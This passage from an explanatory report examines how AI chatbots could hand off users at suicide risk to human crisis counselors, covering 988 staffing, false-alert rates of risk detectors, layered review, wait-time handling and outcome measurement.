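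The Veterans Crisis Line answered 99% of calls within 20 seconds in the same year. It had roughly 1,150 responders for 1.27 million contacts, or about 21 contacts per responder per week. At that ratio, an extra 10,000 handoffs a week would require about 470 more responders. The true number could be higher because most of the line's contacts were calls, which tend to be shorter than chats.

An AI company that wants live handoffs should therefore expect to pay for counselors, either at 988 centers or in its own service. California's centers want an extra $37 million for counselors and other services, an amount the largest AI companies could easily afford.

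Sending people to 911 instead would not solve the problem. Police1's *Most mental health crisis calls still answered by 911, not 988* reports that 911 centers handled at least 24 million mental health crisis calls in 2023 and that 40% of dispatchers in a recent survey felt they lacked adequate tools to help suicidal callers.

### What do crisis lines say about AI referrals?

Crisis lines already hear from people who have talked to a chatbot. The South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reports that callers to India's TeleMANAS helpline increasingly speak to a chatbot first, and that the chatbot sometimes directs them to the helpline. In the US, *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations* (Olson, Madeira and Zuromski, 2026) examines more than 12,000 Crisis Text Line conversations from 2025 in which people mentioned chatbots,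 though a chatbot did not necessarily refer them to the line.

The director of Idaho's 988 hotline told Boise State Public Radio (2026) that the hotline's counselors worry a relationship with a chatbot could make someone less willing to seek traditional therapy. She also promised that young people who contact the hotline will always reach a human. In the UK, Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) raises serious concerns about whether chatbots are safe and effective. No crisis line appears to have published how many people AI services send it, or how many live handoffs it could accept. A company would need both figures before launching a handoff feature.

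### How many alerts would be false?

Suppose one million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them are at risk, the same proportion as in OpenAI's estimate. A hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the people at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

- True alerts: 90% of 1,500 = 1,350
- False alerts: 1% of 998,500 = 9,985
- Share of alerts that are correct: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = about 12%

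The detector wrongly flags only 1% of people who are not at risk, but there are so many of these people that 88% of the alerts would be false. With 1.2 billion users, it would produce about 13.6 million alerts a week, 12 million of them false. For half the alerts to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.86%.

A company also has to check whether its detector's specificity is measured per message or per user. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alert, assuming the errors are independent.

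Making the detector more sensitive usually produces more false alerts. OpenAI said in 2025 that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* notes that young people's distress can be indirect or build up over a conversation, so a detector with a high threshold will miss some of them. But if a lower threshold raised the invented detector's sensitivity to 95% and reduced its specificity to 97%, it would find 75 more people at risk and add 19,970 false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alert.

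### What does a second check change?

A company can run a slower, more careful AI model on the flagged conversations and then have a person review those that remain. The table assumes each check keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 90% of the false ones.

| Checks | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct | At-risk people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
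| Detector and second model | 1,215 | 999 | 55% | 285 |
| Detector, second model and human review | 1,094 | 100 | 92% | 406 |

The final alerts are much more reliable, but the system now misses 27% of the people at risk instead of 10%. The calculation also assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. If both models mistake the same kind of fiction for a real threat, the second will remove fewer false alerts than the table shows.

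The second model adds seconds, but human review can add much more. OpenAI's target for review in Trusted Contact is under an hour. Most of that time may be spent waiting for a reviewer. If each review took five minutes, checking every alert the detector raised across 1.2 billion users would require about 28,000 people working 40 hours a week without breaks. Using the second model first would reduce this to about 5,500. Starting reviews within a minute or two would require more people, because some reviewers would have to be free at any moment.

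For these reasons, the system should not wait for a reviewer before it helps. It can ask the user about suicide and show a helpline immediately, and reserve human review for actions that could do serious harm if the alert is false.

### Which response fits which alert?

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide | A moment of awkwardness | At any plausible sign |
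| Show a helpline and keep talking | Mild annoyance | When the signs are clear or the user says yes |
| Offer a counselor | Little if the user declines, but 45 minutes of a counselor's time if they accept without needing one | When the user wants a person or may be in danger |
| Alert a trusted contact | A frightened friend and a loss of privacy | When the user agreed in advance and a reviewer confirms the concern |
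| Call 911 without consent | Possibly police at the door, and a user who never confides again | When a trained person judges that someone is dying or about to attempt suicide and nothing less drastic will work |

The easiest second check is to ask the user. A novelist, for example, can explain that the words belong to a character, and the system can stop checking. But if a user denies having suicidal thoughts and other signs remain, the system should keep checking, since many participants in Knorr and Ammerman's study had hidden or understated such thoughts.

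Letting people decline a counselor also reduces the number of false alarms that counselors handle. If 30% of the 1,350 people at risk accepted, along with 1% of the 9,985 people flagged by mistake, about 500 people would reach the queue without waiting for a reviewer, and 80% of them would be at risk. But the 945 people at risk who declined would still need the chatbot's attention, and the evidence on refusals suggests that they could include some of those in greatest danger.

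### What should happen while the user waits?

The system should check availability before it mentions a counselor. Vibrant already gives states and crisis centers dashboards with nearly real-time figures on volume and waits, according to GAO. An AI company would need an agreement to use such data, though a simple signal that a counselor is free would be enough. If chat counselors are busy, the chatbot could say:

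> The wait for a chat may be more than five minutes. A phone call is usually quicker. Would you rather call now, or wait here with me?

The system also has to know which services are currently open. In July 2025, the 988 Lifeline closed its specialized service for LGBTQ+ young people, which had accounted for about 10% of contacts. KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that the service has since reopened. A chatbot with an outdated list could have offered the service while it was closed or failed to offer it after it reopened.

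While the user is in the queue, the chatbot should keep talking to them, give honest updates and let them change their mind. It should not put the same person in two queues, because that could occupy two counselors. If the user closes the app, the chatbot should notify them when a counselor is ready.

The chatbot should also explain at the start what will happen if nobody answers. For Dana, who agreed to a counselor at midnight, it could say, "If nobody joins by 12:10, I'll help you call 988. I can also message Sam if you'd like." Dana then knows she won't be waiting indefinitely, and she doesn't have to think of another option when she is tired and upset.

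A fallback has to work at night and when other parts of the service fail. Mobile crisis teams often struggle to staff nights, weekends and holidays (Hepburn, *SAMHSA Releases Updated National Behavioral Health Crisis Care Guidelines*), so a chatbot should not promise a visit without checking that a team is available. In an older test by CrisisTalk, Claude answered a message from a suicidal user with a notice that the account had reached its message limit. CrisisTalk reasonably argues that chatbots should respond to an emergency even after a user reaches the limit.

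Companies should plan for surges as well. A sharp rise in texts and chats in June and July 2024 lowered 988's answer rates and lengthened its waits. Before 988 began routing calls by approximate location, Vibrant estimated how volume would change in each state and met with the states that expected the largest increases. An AI company could do the same, then launch handoffs for a small share of users and limit the number of handoffs each hour. Users above the limit would still get the helpline's contact details and the chatbot's support.

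### What should a company measure?

No single number can show whether handoffs work, because each one leaves somebody out.

| Measure | What it shows | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted, as a share of everyone the system decided needed a human | Whether people want the help offered | It omits people the detector missed, and pressure can raise it |
| Calls and chats answered | Whether the responders have enough capacity | It says nothing about the conversation, and some people disconnect because they changed their minds |
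| Time to a human | How long people spend waiting | An average can hide very long waits and omit people who gave up |
| Questions the user had to answer again | Whether the handoff note was useful | A counselor should repeat questions about safety, and may ask too little if they trust a wrong note |
| Follow-up contact | Whether the person got help and what went wrong | People who don't reply may be well, annoyed, in the hospital or dead |
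| Harm, including suicide attempts, deaths and unwanted police visits | Whether the system makes people safer | The company may never learn of it, and can't tell what would have happened otherwise |

Reported waiting times depend heavily on when timing starts. SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* starts timing only after the person has chosen a service from the menu. An AI company should start timing when the user accepts the offer and stop when a counselor sends a first message. It should publish the median wait, the wait that 95% of people stay under, and the share of people who left before anyone answered.

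The people the detector misses are especially hard to count. In the example, it misses 150 people among nearly 989,000 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600, so reviewers would have to read thousands of randomly chosen private conversations to find even one. A less intrusive method is to ask volunteers about their suicidal thoughts and compare their answers with the detector's results, although people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

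Follow-up takes staff time that insurers often do not pay for. Centerstone completed 16,380 follow-up contacts in 2025, compared with 305,207 calls, texts and chats. A chatbot can ask a short question the next day at almost no cost, but a human should contact the people who seemed to be in the most danger, if they agreed to be contacted.

Harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. Suppose two in every 1,000 people offered a handoff would otherwise die by suicide within a year, and handoffs prevent a quarter of those deaths. A randomized trial would need about 110,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could run such a trial alone, and any company that tried would also need access to death records.

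After 988 launched, suicides among young people fell more in the states that used it most (18%, against 11% overall), according to PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026). These national data make it more plausible that 988 helped, but PolicyLab cautions that they don't prove causation. An AI company with far fewer handoffs should be even more careful about claiming to have saved lives. It should have outside clinicians investigate every known death and serious injury after an alert, a refused offer or a failed handoff, because a single case can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in averages.
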